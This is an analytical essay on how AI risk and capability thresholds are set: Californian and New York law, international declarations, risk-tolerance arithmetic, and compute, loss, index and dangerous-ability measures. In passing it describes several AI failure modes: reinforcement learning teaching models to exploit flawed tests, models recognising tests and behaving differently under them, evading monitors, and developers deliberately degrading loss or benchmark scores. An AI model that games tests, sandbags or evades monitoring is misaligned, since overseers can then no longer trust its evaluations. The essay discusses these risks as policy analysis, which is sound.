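Companies usually justify their thresholds by describing how an ability could lead to a disaster. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examined the first policies and found that companies seemed mostly to ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. A company that ignores likelihood may set its threshold too low if attackers lack access to the model or society has good defences, and too high if many people are already trying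 to cause such harm.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets numerical thresholds for harm. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's control, or, without human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault or theft if a person did it.

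Developers do not have to withdraw a model that poses such a risk. According to CalMatters, a large developer must publish a framework on how it manages catastrophic risk and send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write frameworks they can easily comply with.

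The definition includes no reason for choosing 50. The threshold in an earlier draft was more than 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and legislators halved it while leaving the $1 billion unchanged. If the two thresholds are meant to represent equally bad harms, the change doubled the damage equivalent to one victim, from $10 million to $20 million. The legislature probably didn't intend to set a dollar value per victim, especially as the 50 can include people who are injured but survive.

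New York's number is easier to explain because the state adopted California's definition. The RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 an amendment brought key definitions into line with California's, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states now define catastrophic risk identically. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents.

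Copying California is a reasonable way to spare companies two sets of paperwork. But 50 could then become the standard American figure without anyone having defended it, much as other agencies adopted the FDA's one-in-a-million threshold.

The larger gap is that both laws specify how severe a catastrophe must be, but not how probable it must be before a developer has to treat the risk as "material". One company could call a risk material at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and another at 1 in a million. American courts faced the same difficulty with the word "significant" in the benzene case. The vagueness does limited damage in a law that mainly requires disclosure, but it would matter much more if crossing the line meant withdrawing a product.

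### What governments have agreed

Governments have gone furthest with bans on particular uses of AI. The EU's AI Act prohibits some. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these required measuring a model's capabilities.

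Governments have mostly agreed on procedures for the most advanced models. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and the prime ministers of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with leaders and ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries had joined by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not joined.

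The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not say what those thresholds are, who would choose them, or what states would have to do after meeting. Even so, under this proposal a shared threshold would be useful without a penalty agreed in advance, because everyone would know when to start negotiating.

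On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, France and Japan joined this time, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta.

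In the Paris Declaration's most concrete promise, developers commit to having a reliable way to shut down any model they run, including models still in training or used only in-house. The Global Call's example about systems that people cannot shut down is similar, but it would prohibit building such systems, whereas the declaration requires developers to install an off switch and lets them decide when to use it.

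The signatories also promise to work on common evaluation methods, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and share warnings about serious incidents. This is useful groundwork, because companies could not keep to a common capability threshold if each tested for it differently. But the declaration sets no threshold. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call, said the declaration lacked teeth.

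The Global Call's organisers had suggested two modest ways to meet their deadline. The UN General Assembly could pass a resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or a group of willing states could start treaty talks themselves. Neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration opens such talks. On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That timetable would end almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

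### From a tolerated risk to a tolerable ability

A risk threshold directly limits how probable a given harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, advise companies to choose a risk threshold first, then estimate which model abilities would push the risk above it, and make those abilities their capability thresholds. Companies would rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions, because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how many people it might kill.

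A simplified example shows what the first step adds. Suppose a government will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Each year 100 groups attempt such an attack, and without AI each has a 1 in 10 million chance of success. For chances this small,

yearly chance of an attack ≈ attempts per year × chance that each attempt succeeds

which gives 1 in 100,000. An AI model could therefore make each attempt ten times as likely to succeed before the risk reached the limit. If 1,000 groups were trying, the risk would be at the limit already and the model could not help them at all.

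| Attempts a year | Yearly chance of an attack without AI | Largest permitted increase in each attempt's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | 100-fold |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | Tenfold |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None, and the risk is already ten times the limit |

A company that set its capability threshold at "a tenfold improvement in an attacker's chances" would exactly meet the government's limit if attackers made 100 attempts a year. If they made 1,000, the same threshold would allow a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, even though the model and its test scores would be identical.

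The example also leaves out most of what AI might change. Jackson and colleagues describe models of cyberattacks in which AI can increase the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Because these effects multiply, tripling both the number of attempts and their chance of success would raise the risk ninefold, just inside the limit in the 100-attempt case. Quadrupling both would raise it sixteenfold and exceed the limit. A test that measures only how much an AI model helps one attacker would miss the increase in the number of attempts.

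Nobody can check an estimate like 1 in 10 million against experience. Suppose 100 groups had each tried once a year for 30 years and all 3,000 attempts had failed. By the surgeons' rule for disasters that have not yet happened, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that each attempt's chance of success was below about 1 in 1,000, a limit 10,000 times the figure in the example. An expert who put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million would be claiming a lot of knowledge, yet the permitted help would range from a hundredfold increase at the low estimate to none at the high one.

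This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve. They also worry about incentives, because a company that commits to a risk tolerance in advance cannot later decide that a higher risk is acceptable, but it can still produce a conveniently low estimate.

One remedy they suggest is to have a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, such as getting the idea for a biological weapon, acquiring the material or releasing it. This would make it harder for any one assessor to deliberately manipulate the total, but it would not correct optimism that the assessors share. Multiplying their estimates together compounds that error. With five stages, if every estimate was half what it should be, the final figure would be 1/32 of the correct one.

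Estimating the expected deaths under each threshold is useful even when the numbers are poor. A company has to write down how many attackers it assumes, and outsiders such as intelligence agencies may have better estimates. The company can also compare dangers. It might find that its threshold for hacking allows a hundred times more expected deaths than its threshold for biological weapons, which it could not learn by comparing descriptions of what a model can do at each threshold.

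### How strict is 1 in 10,000?

The tolerance in the example is lenient by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that regulators set for accidents killing 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. Switzerland's environment office set the corresponding limits for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. The two acceptable levels differ by a factor of 100,000 for the same number of deaths.

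Part of the difference may come from what each limit covers. A limit for one tunnel should be much stricter than a limit for all the tunnels in a country combined, because the risks add up. American regulators once allowed rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is only slightly more lenient because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

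AI companies would face this problem on a larger scale. If a government tolerated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance for each of 20 kinds of attack, the chance of at least one would be about 1 in 500 each year. Calculating risk over a single year would suit a company's planning cycle, but it would leave out deaths from a biological weapon that someone started work on with a model's help and might need several years to finish.

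A threshold of "1 in 10,000" means little unless it also specifies the dangers it covers, the period, the people at risk, and whether it applies to one model, one company or all of them.

### Measuring only the increase

If the government in the example chose Britain's acceptable level of 1 in a million, the risk from the 100 groups would already be ten times too high even without AI, so banning every model would not bring it down to the limit. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues therefore think it is usually better to limit the *marginal risk*, the increase that AI causes. They would state this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

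Companies have not agreed on a baseline for measuring increases in risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists baselines that developers use, including what people can do without AI, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' current models. The last two change as companies release new models.

If a red line allows each new model to raise the risk by up to 20% over the previous model, thirteen releases in a row can comply and still leave the risk more than ten times higher than where it started. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Climate negotiators avoided it by measuring warming from a fixed baseline in the late nineteenth century. If they had instead allowed a small increase each decade over the last, total warming would have had no limit.

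Using competitors' models as the baseline can also hide risk that companies create together. If two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and either model alone would make attacks ten times as likely to succeed, each company can truthfully say that its own model added nothing, because attackers would otherwise have used the other. Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's action, and that test would excuse both companies. Koessler and colleagues also warn against including rivals' expected releases in the baseline, since every company could then justify its own recklessness by predicting that others will be reckless.

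Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models is sometimes justified. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, withholding one more model may deprive its users of large benefits without protecting anyone. European transport regulators apply a similar principle, that a new system should be at least as safe as existing ones. This works for trains because existing ones have a long safety record and regulators have accepted the risk they pose. The fact that a rival's latest AI model is on sale does not mean that anyone has accepted its risk.

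A fixed baseline, such as the risk before capable chatbots existed, would prevent the total risk from rising unnoticed. But that baseline will become harder to estimate. Jackson and colleagues point out that data on attacks without AI will become scarce as attackers build AI into their work, often in ways investigators cannot see. Researchers may have to recruit volunteers to attempt parts of a task with and without a model.

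### Tolerances that companies do not state

Companies could have used the Seoul commitments to publish risk thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Policies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions, and several assessed risk relative to competitors.

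Stelling and colleagues work at the non-profit SaferAI and took their criteria from a risk management scheme that some of them had helped to design. A different scheme might have produced higher totals. They also scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. Neither point does much to excuse the companies' scores on risk tolerance, because an unwritten tolerance cannot restrain a company, and outsiders cannot tell when it has changed.

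The low scores are partly excusable. If nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-assisted attack to within a factor of a hundred, a company that published a limit of 1 in 10,000 might seem to know more than it does. But a tolerance states how much risk the company will accept, and it can be exact even when the estimate of the risk is poor. The NRC set safety goals for reactors even though nobody could verify the accident probabilities. Stelling and colleagues also found that a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median score, so companies could add much of what is missing without new science.

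Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires signatories to say how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each serious danger, they must normally define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what their models can do, and allow a safety margin. They must also justify their criteria and should not proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

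Companies that follow the code must therefore give the reasoning that most companies had left out, but each still chooses its own level of acceptable risk. They must also model risk with "state of the art" methods, which the code does not define. According to Jackson and colleagues, experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

### Who should choose the tolerance

A company that releases a model accepts some risk on other people's behalf, whether or not it writes down how much. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a release that adds 0.01% to the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon. The company receives the revenue, while nearly all the possible victims are outsiders who never agreed to the risk. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, though they encourage companies to start experimenting with thresholds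 in the meantime.

The usual objection, that regulators know too little about AI, is a good reason to involve companies in estimating the risk, but not to let them choose how much is tolerable. Neither companies nor governments have enough information to make the estimate alone. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about would-be attackers and weaknesses in public defences. In the worked example, a company could measure how much its model improved an attacker's chances, but only a security service could say whether there were 100 attempts a year or 1,000.

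It is less clear that a regulator, rather than a legislature, should make this choice. In the benzene case, Justice Rehnquist thought Congress should have decided how much safety to require. California's legislators have already decided which catastrophes count, and could add a probability or tell an agency to propose one for their approval. They would then have to publicly defend allowing a certain number of deaths, which may be why legislatures often prefer words like "material".

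Whoever chooses how much risk to allow will also have to weigh the benefits, and other industries offer little help with this. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit justifies the risk of one death, and they measured the benefit by airlines' revenue. Revenue could understate the benefits of AI, because a drug that researchers discover with it may be worth far more to patients than the AI developer ever earns from it. But a company that counts every possible future cure as a benefit could justify almost any risk.

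Some researchers want the public to take part directly, for example through panels that include many kinds of people affected by AI. Participants at a meeting described by the Global Network Initiative, a human-rights alliance of companies and campaign groups, also said that red lines should draw on the knowledge of affected communities. An open invitation to comment would probably not be enough. When the FDA asked the public what cancer risk to tolerate in meat, it received two comments on the whole proposal. A panel might give a more useful answer if its members had time to learn what a 1 in 10,000 risk means and to compare it with risks they already live with.

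No national process can represent everyone at risk, because an epidemic that starts with one company's model would spread to other countries. Critics raised the same objection to the planetary boundaries, for which a group of scientists based in rich countries decided what was safe for the world. The signatories of the September call, who at least include Kenya and South Africa, ask that countries in every region have access to the expertise needed to judge the risks. If the institution they propose is to convene states when a threshold is crossed, those states, including ones without AI developers, would need a say in setting the threshold.

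## What an AI limit should measure

Once someone has decided how much risk to allow, developers and inspectors need something they can measure. The American soot limit uses the concentration of fine particles. Illness increases with that concentration, anyone with the right instrument can check it, a state would struggle to fake it, and a microgram means the same now as it did thirty years ago. Nobody has found a quantity for AI that meets all four conditions. The main candidates are the computation used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, its combined score on many exams, and its results on tests for particular dangerous abilities.

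### Training computation

The EU and California count the arithmetic operations that a developer performs in training a model. For a standard language model, the main stage of training takes roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold of 10^25. The AI Act presumes that a model above that threshold poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, though the developer can contest this. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26.

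Policymakers chose both numbers to cover the largest models and leave smaller developers alone, not because danger begins there. EU negotiators settled on theirs in December 2023, when GPT-4 was one of very few models thought to exceed it. California's figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, when no known model had used that much computation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number remains in California's law.

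*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why computation was a useful measure for regulators. Developers were improving their models mainly through bigger *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Pretraining takes chips and electricity, which are scarce enough for regulators to track. The amount of computation also roughly predicted how capable a model would be, so regulators could prepare before training started.

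This kind of threshold permits more ability as methods improve. Suppose researchers cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years and 1.2 × 10^24 in four, well below both thresholds.

This may already be happening. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably fewer. The count includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replied to that post that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. But a model below 10^26 is not a "frontier model" under California's definition, however capable it is.

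The disclosure also casts doubt on how well outsiders can check how much computation a company uses. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said people often overestimate his company's use, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心. Counting a company's chips does not reveal how many it used for a particular model. backslashN worries that this undermines proposed international agreements based on monitoring large computing centres, because a smaller, unmonitored centre might be enough to train a dangerous model. That would require methods as good as Anthropic's, though such methods tend to spread to other developers.

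### Perplexity and pretraining loss

Another option is to measure what pretraining achieves instead of what goes into it. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to each token that really came next, reverses its sign and averages the results:

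loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, and lower is better for both. Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3, or 0.77, and its perplexity is about 2.2. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

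On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The table uses the figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column is one divided by the perplexity, which is the probability a model typically assigns to the correct token.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
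|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate but would take less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was partly an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of test text.

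### A common limit with no number yet

Pachocki wants AI developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to current monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity would remain a useful measure even if AI systems did most of the research.

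OpenAI's chief scientist does not know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and he did not propose that range as the limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, with developers required to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the two call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman give no number for the first limit, do not say who would check compliance and propose no penalty.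 The Canadian commentator Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

That is true for now, since a limit without a number cannot restrain anyone. Choosing what to measure first is still useful groundwork, like the Paris Declaration's promise of common evaluation methods. But perplexity does not fit the essay's aim very well. A loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code does not show how far a model exceeds people or identify any particular harm. The planetary boundaries have a similar weakness where they use stand-ins, such as the extinction rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

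### What a loss limit would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss does not reflect *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code.

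*Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, tabulates his comparison of four OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not reduce its loss, so a limit on loss would also miss abilities gained that way.

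OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. A limit set only slightly below GPT-4's loss could have allowed most of that improvement.

Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would allow. He used 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a linear relation to predict each model's score on a public capability index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%.

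If the same held for the leading companies, capping the loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would. The companies that trained his 19 models could improve both stages of training, whereas a company under a cap would put all its effort into the stages the cap did not cover, and might improve them faster. Halving the speed could still be worthwhile if it gave safety researchers time to catch up.

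The evidence is strong enough to rule out loss as the only limit, although Pachocki did not propose that. Loss is a better measure than computation in one respect, because it falls when researchers find a more efficient way to pretrain a model, even if the computation stays the same. A limit on loss would therefore not erode as the EU's and California's thresholds do.

### Rewards for looking weak

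Developers normally want their models to score well, but a limit on ability would give some of them a reason to score poorly, and loss is easy to worsen on purpose. Suppose a developer makes its model put 10% of its probability on nonsense tokens. Every correct token then gets a tenth less probability, and the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. A model whose true loss was 0.70 would score 0.81 and look weaker than models OpenAI already has. The model would still rank the sensible tokens in the same order, so the developer could filter out the nonsense in normal use with almost no drop in performance.

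Kaplan thinks companies could very easily evade a loss limit in ways like this. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be trivial, but suspects that most other measures would be easier to game. An inspector with full access to the model could probably catch crude tricks, but it would be harder to prove subtler ones, such as training on data that makes the model slightly worse at the kind of text in the test.

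Even honest companies' loss figures are hard to compare, because models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. If the first splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. A limit that stops models with a loss below 0.70 would stop only the second. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct, and Ivanov corrected for it in his study.

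Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI measured its losses on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. If OpenAI published the code, other developers could train on it, deliberately or not, and the results would mean little. An independent body could keep a secret text and run every company's model on it, but companies would have to give it access to their unreleased models. For now, each company measures loss with its own software, and Kaplan says outsiders can compare only how fast the curves fall.

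Kaplan's last objection is that a loss limit could increase the danger. Companies would move effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. A model that is rewarded for passing a flawed test may learn to exploit the flaw. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan describes his evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and a company that did more reinforcement learning might also get better at repairing its environments. Still, a regulator that limits one method of developing a dangerous ability should expect companies to switch to another.

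Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is closest to the danger he most wants to avoid, AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. Anthropic offered to share data with OpenAI and other developers, but Kaplan did not propose a number either.

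### Indexes of overall capability

A capability index combines a model's results on many tests, called benchmarks, into a single score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the best-known public index and finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training have improved by only 6 points a year. An index therefore reflects gains from reinforcement learning that loss does not.

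According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that also underlies many school and intelligence tests. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In the simplest version,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model two units above it has an 88% chance. The method separates models poorly when the questions are too easy. A model five units above a test's difficulty would get 99.3% of the answers right, and one six units above would get 99.8%, a difference of about one mistake on a test of 200 questions.

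*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that the score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was less certain because most benchmarks were too easy for the model. Someone has to keep writing harder benchmarks, and the choice of benchmarks affects the results. A model can rank higher on an index that emphasises mathematics than on one that emphasises office work, though both are reasonable choices.

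Outsiders can test released models and recalculate a public index. They cannot reproduce Anthropic's version, because it also uses many internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Even the public scores are imprecise. Epoch's range for o1's score is nearly three points wide, or about ten weeks of progress at the recent rate. That imprecision hardly matters for following a trend, but it could affect whether a particular model is judged to be over a limit.

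A company could game an index by training its model to do badly on the benchmarks or by putting little effort into testing it. Marketing would limit this somewhat, because a company that reported a low score to regulators would find it awkward to advertise a high one. This check doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally, which may be the ones that speed up AI research the most.

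An index also treats beneficial and dangerous abilities alike. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a biological weapon, and developers can remove some dangerous knowledge without affecting much else. The index is therefore only a little better than loss as a measure of harm.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Testers can also look directly for the ability that worries them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and chemistry and in hacking, to find out what an attacker could turn the model into. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" level in these areas. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biological tests, at least one other downloadable model came close to matching the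 altered version without such training.

Tests like this measure the harm much more directly than loss or a general index does, but the result depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI used its own advanced training methods. A company that only asked the standard model questions about dangerous topics would probably have found less, and could have reported less danger. Outsiders can repeat OpenAI's experiment because they can download the model. For most leading models, they would need the developer's permission and deep access.

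A test can also miss a dangerous ability because the testers made too few attempts. If a model fails at a task 60 times in a row, the surgeons' rule for disasters that have not yet happened puts an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, on its chance of success. At that rate, an attacker who ran the model 1,000 times would succeed about 50 times. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by making more attempts, which is easier when a computer can check the answers, as in hacking, than when each attempt needs a laboratory.

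These tests may also become less reliable as models improve. Pachocki expects models in the 0.68–0.70 range to be better at recognising when someone is testing them, so they could behave differently under test. A model that seemed harmless in its developer's tests may also become dangerous once attackers find a better way to prompt it or connect it to new software. No one can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

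### Which quantity suits which use

| Quantity | Does it track harm? | Can outsiders check it? | Can a company game it? | Does it keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Loosely | Roughly, from chips and electricity | With some effort | No, methods become more efficient |
| Pretraining loss | Loosely, and it misses later training | Only with access to the model and a shared secret text | Easily | Partly, since later training changes what a given loss allows |
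| Capability index | Loosely, but it includes later training | Yes, for released models | Yes, though marketing discourages it | Until the exams become too easy |
| Dangerous-ability tests | Most directly | Usually only with deep access | Yes, by testing half-heartedly | Only if testers keep repeating and updating them |

Computation is a suitable measure for deciding which developers have to test their models and report the results, which is mostly how the EU and California use it. It is known before training begins, and if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the main consequence is unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, so a computation threshold needs regular revision and a second way to cover capable models that fall below it. Computation would be a poor basis for a red line, because the same amount produces more capable models each year.

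Loss is most useful during pretraining, when a model cannot yet do much worth testing. Developers can forecast it and notice when it falls faster than expected. A company could agree to pause for more thorough tests whenever its loss reached a new low. It would have less reason to cheat on this rule than on a limit that stopped development altogether. An index can serve the same purpose after reinforcement learning, and is better for tracking how fast the whole industry is moving.

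A decision to halt development or withhold a model should rest mainly on tests for dangerous abilities, because only these tests identify what is likely to go wrong. But a developer should not treat a failure to find such abilities as proof of safety, especially when loss or an index shows that the model is far more capable than the models testers understand.

Any mix of measures also needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either test can trigger a halt, 4% of dangerous models get through and 19% of harmless ones are stopped. If a halt requires both tests to flag a model, 36% of dangerous models get through and 1% of harmless ones are stopped. The choice of rule could matter as much as the numbers, but neither Pachocki nor Kaplan has proposed one.

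## How AI developers' thresholds have changed

An AI company can rewrite its own thresholds at any time, and the three companies with the longest records have done so often. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions between the policy's introduction in September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, replaced it in April 2025 and began another overhaul in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. All three companies have expanded the dangers their frameworks cover and added safeguards, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also given themselves more room to proceed without the safeguards they first promised.

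### What the revisions changed

A revision can tighten, loosen or clarify a policy, or replace a test with somebody's judgement. Some of the main revisions did two of these at once.

| Date | Company | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Longest gap between rounds of tests goes from three months to six | Loosening |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Policy starts to cover models that might deceive their developers | Tightening |
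| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and two thresholds for AI research instead of one | Tightening and clarification |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Company may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without comparable ones | Loosening |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Loosening |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Tightening |
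| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular risk reports, but no commitment to pause | Loosening, with judgement replacing a test |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Clearer definition of AI that doubles the pace of progress | Clarification |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Stricter security and an extra tier of capability levels | Tightening |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools | Tightening |
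| September 2026 | OpenAI | Guidelines for a written safety argument before frontier training continues | Tightening, but dependent on judgement |

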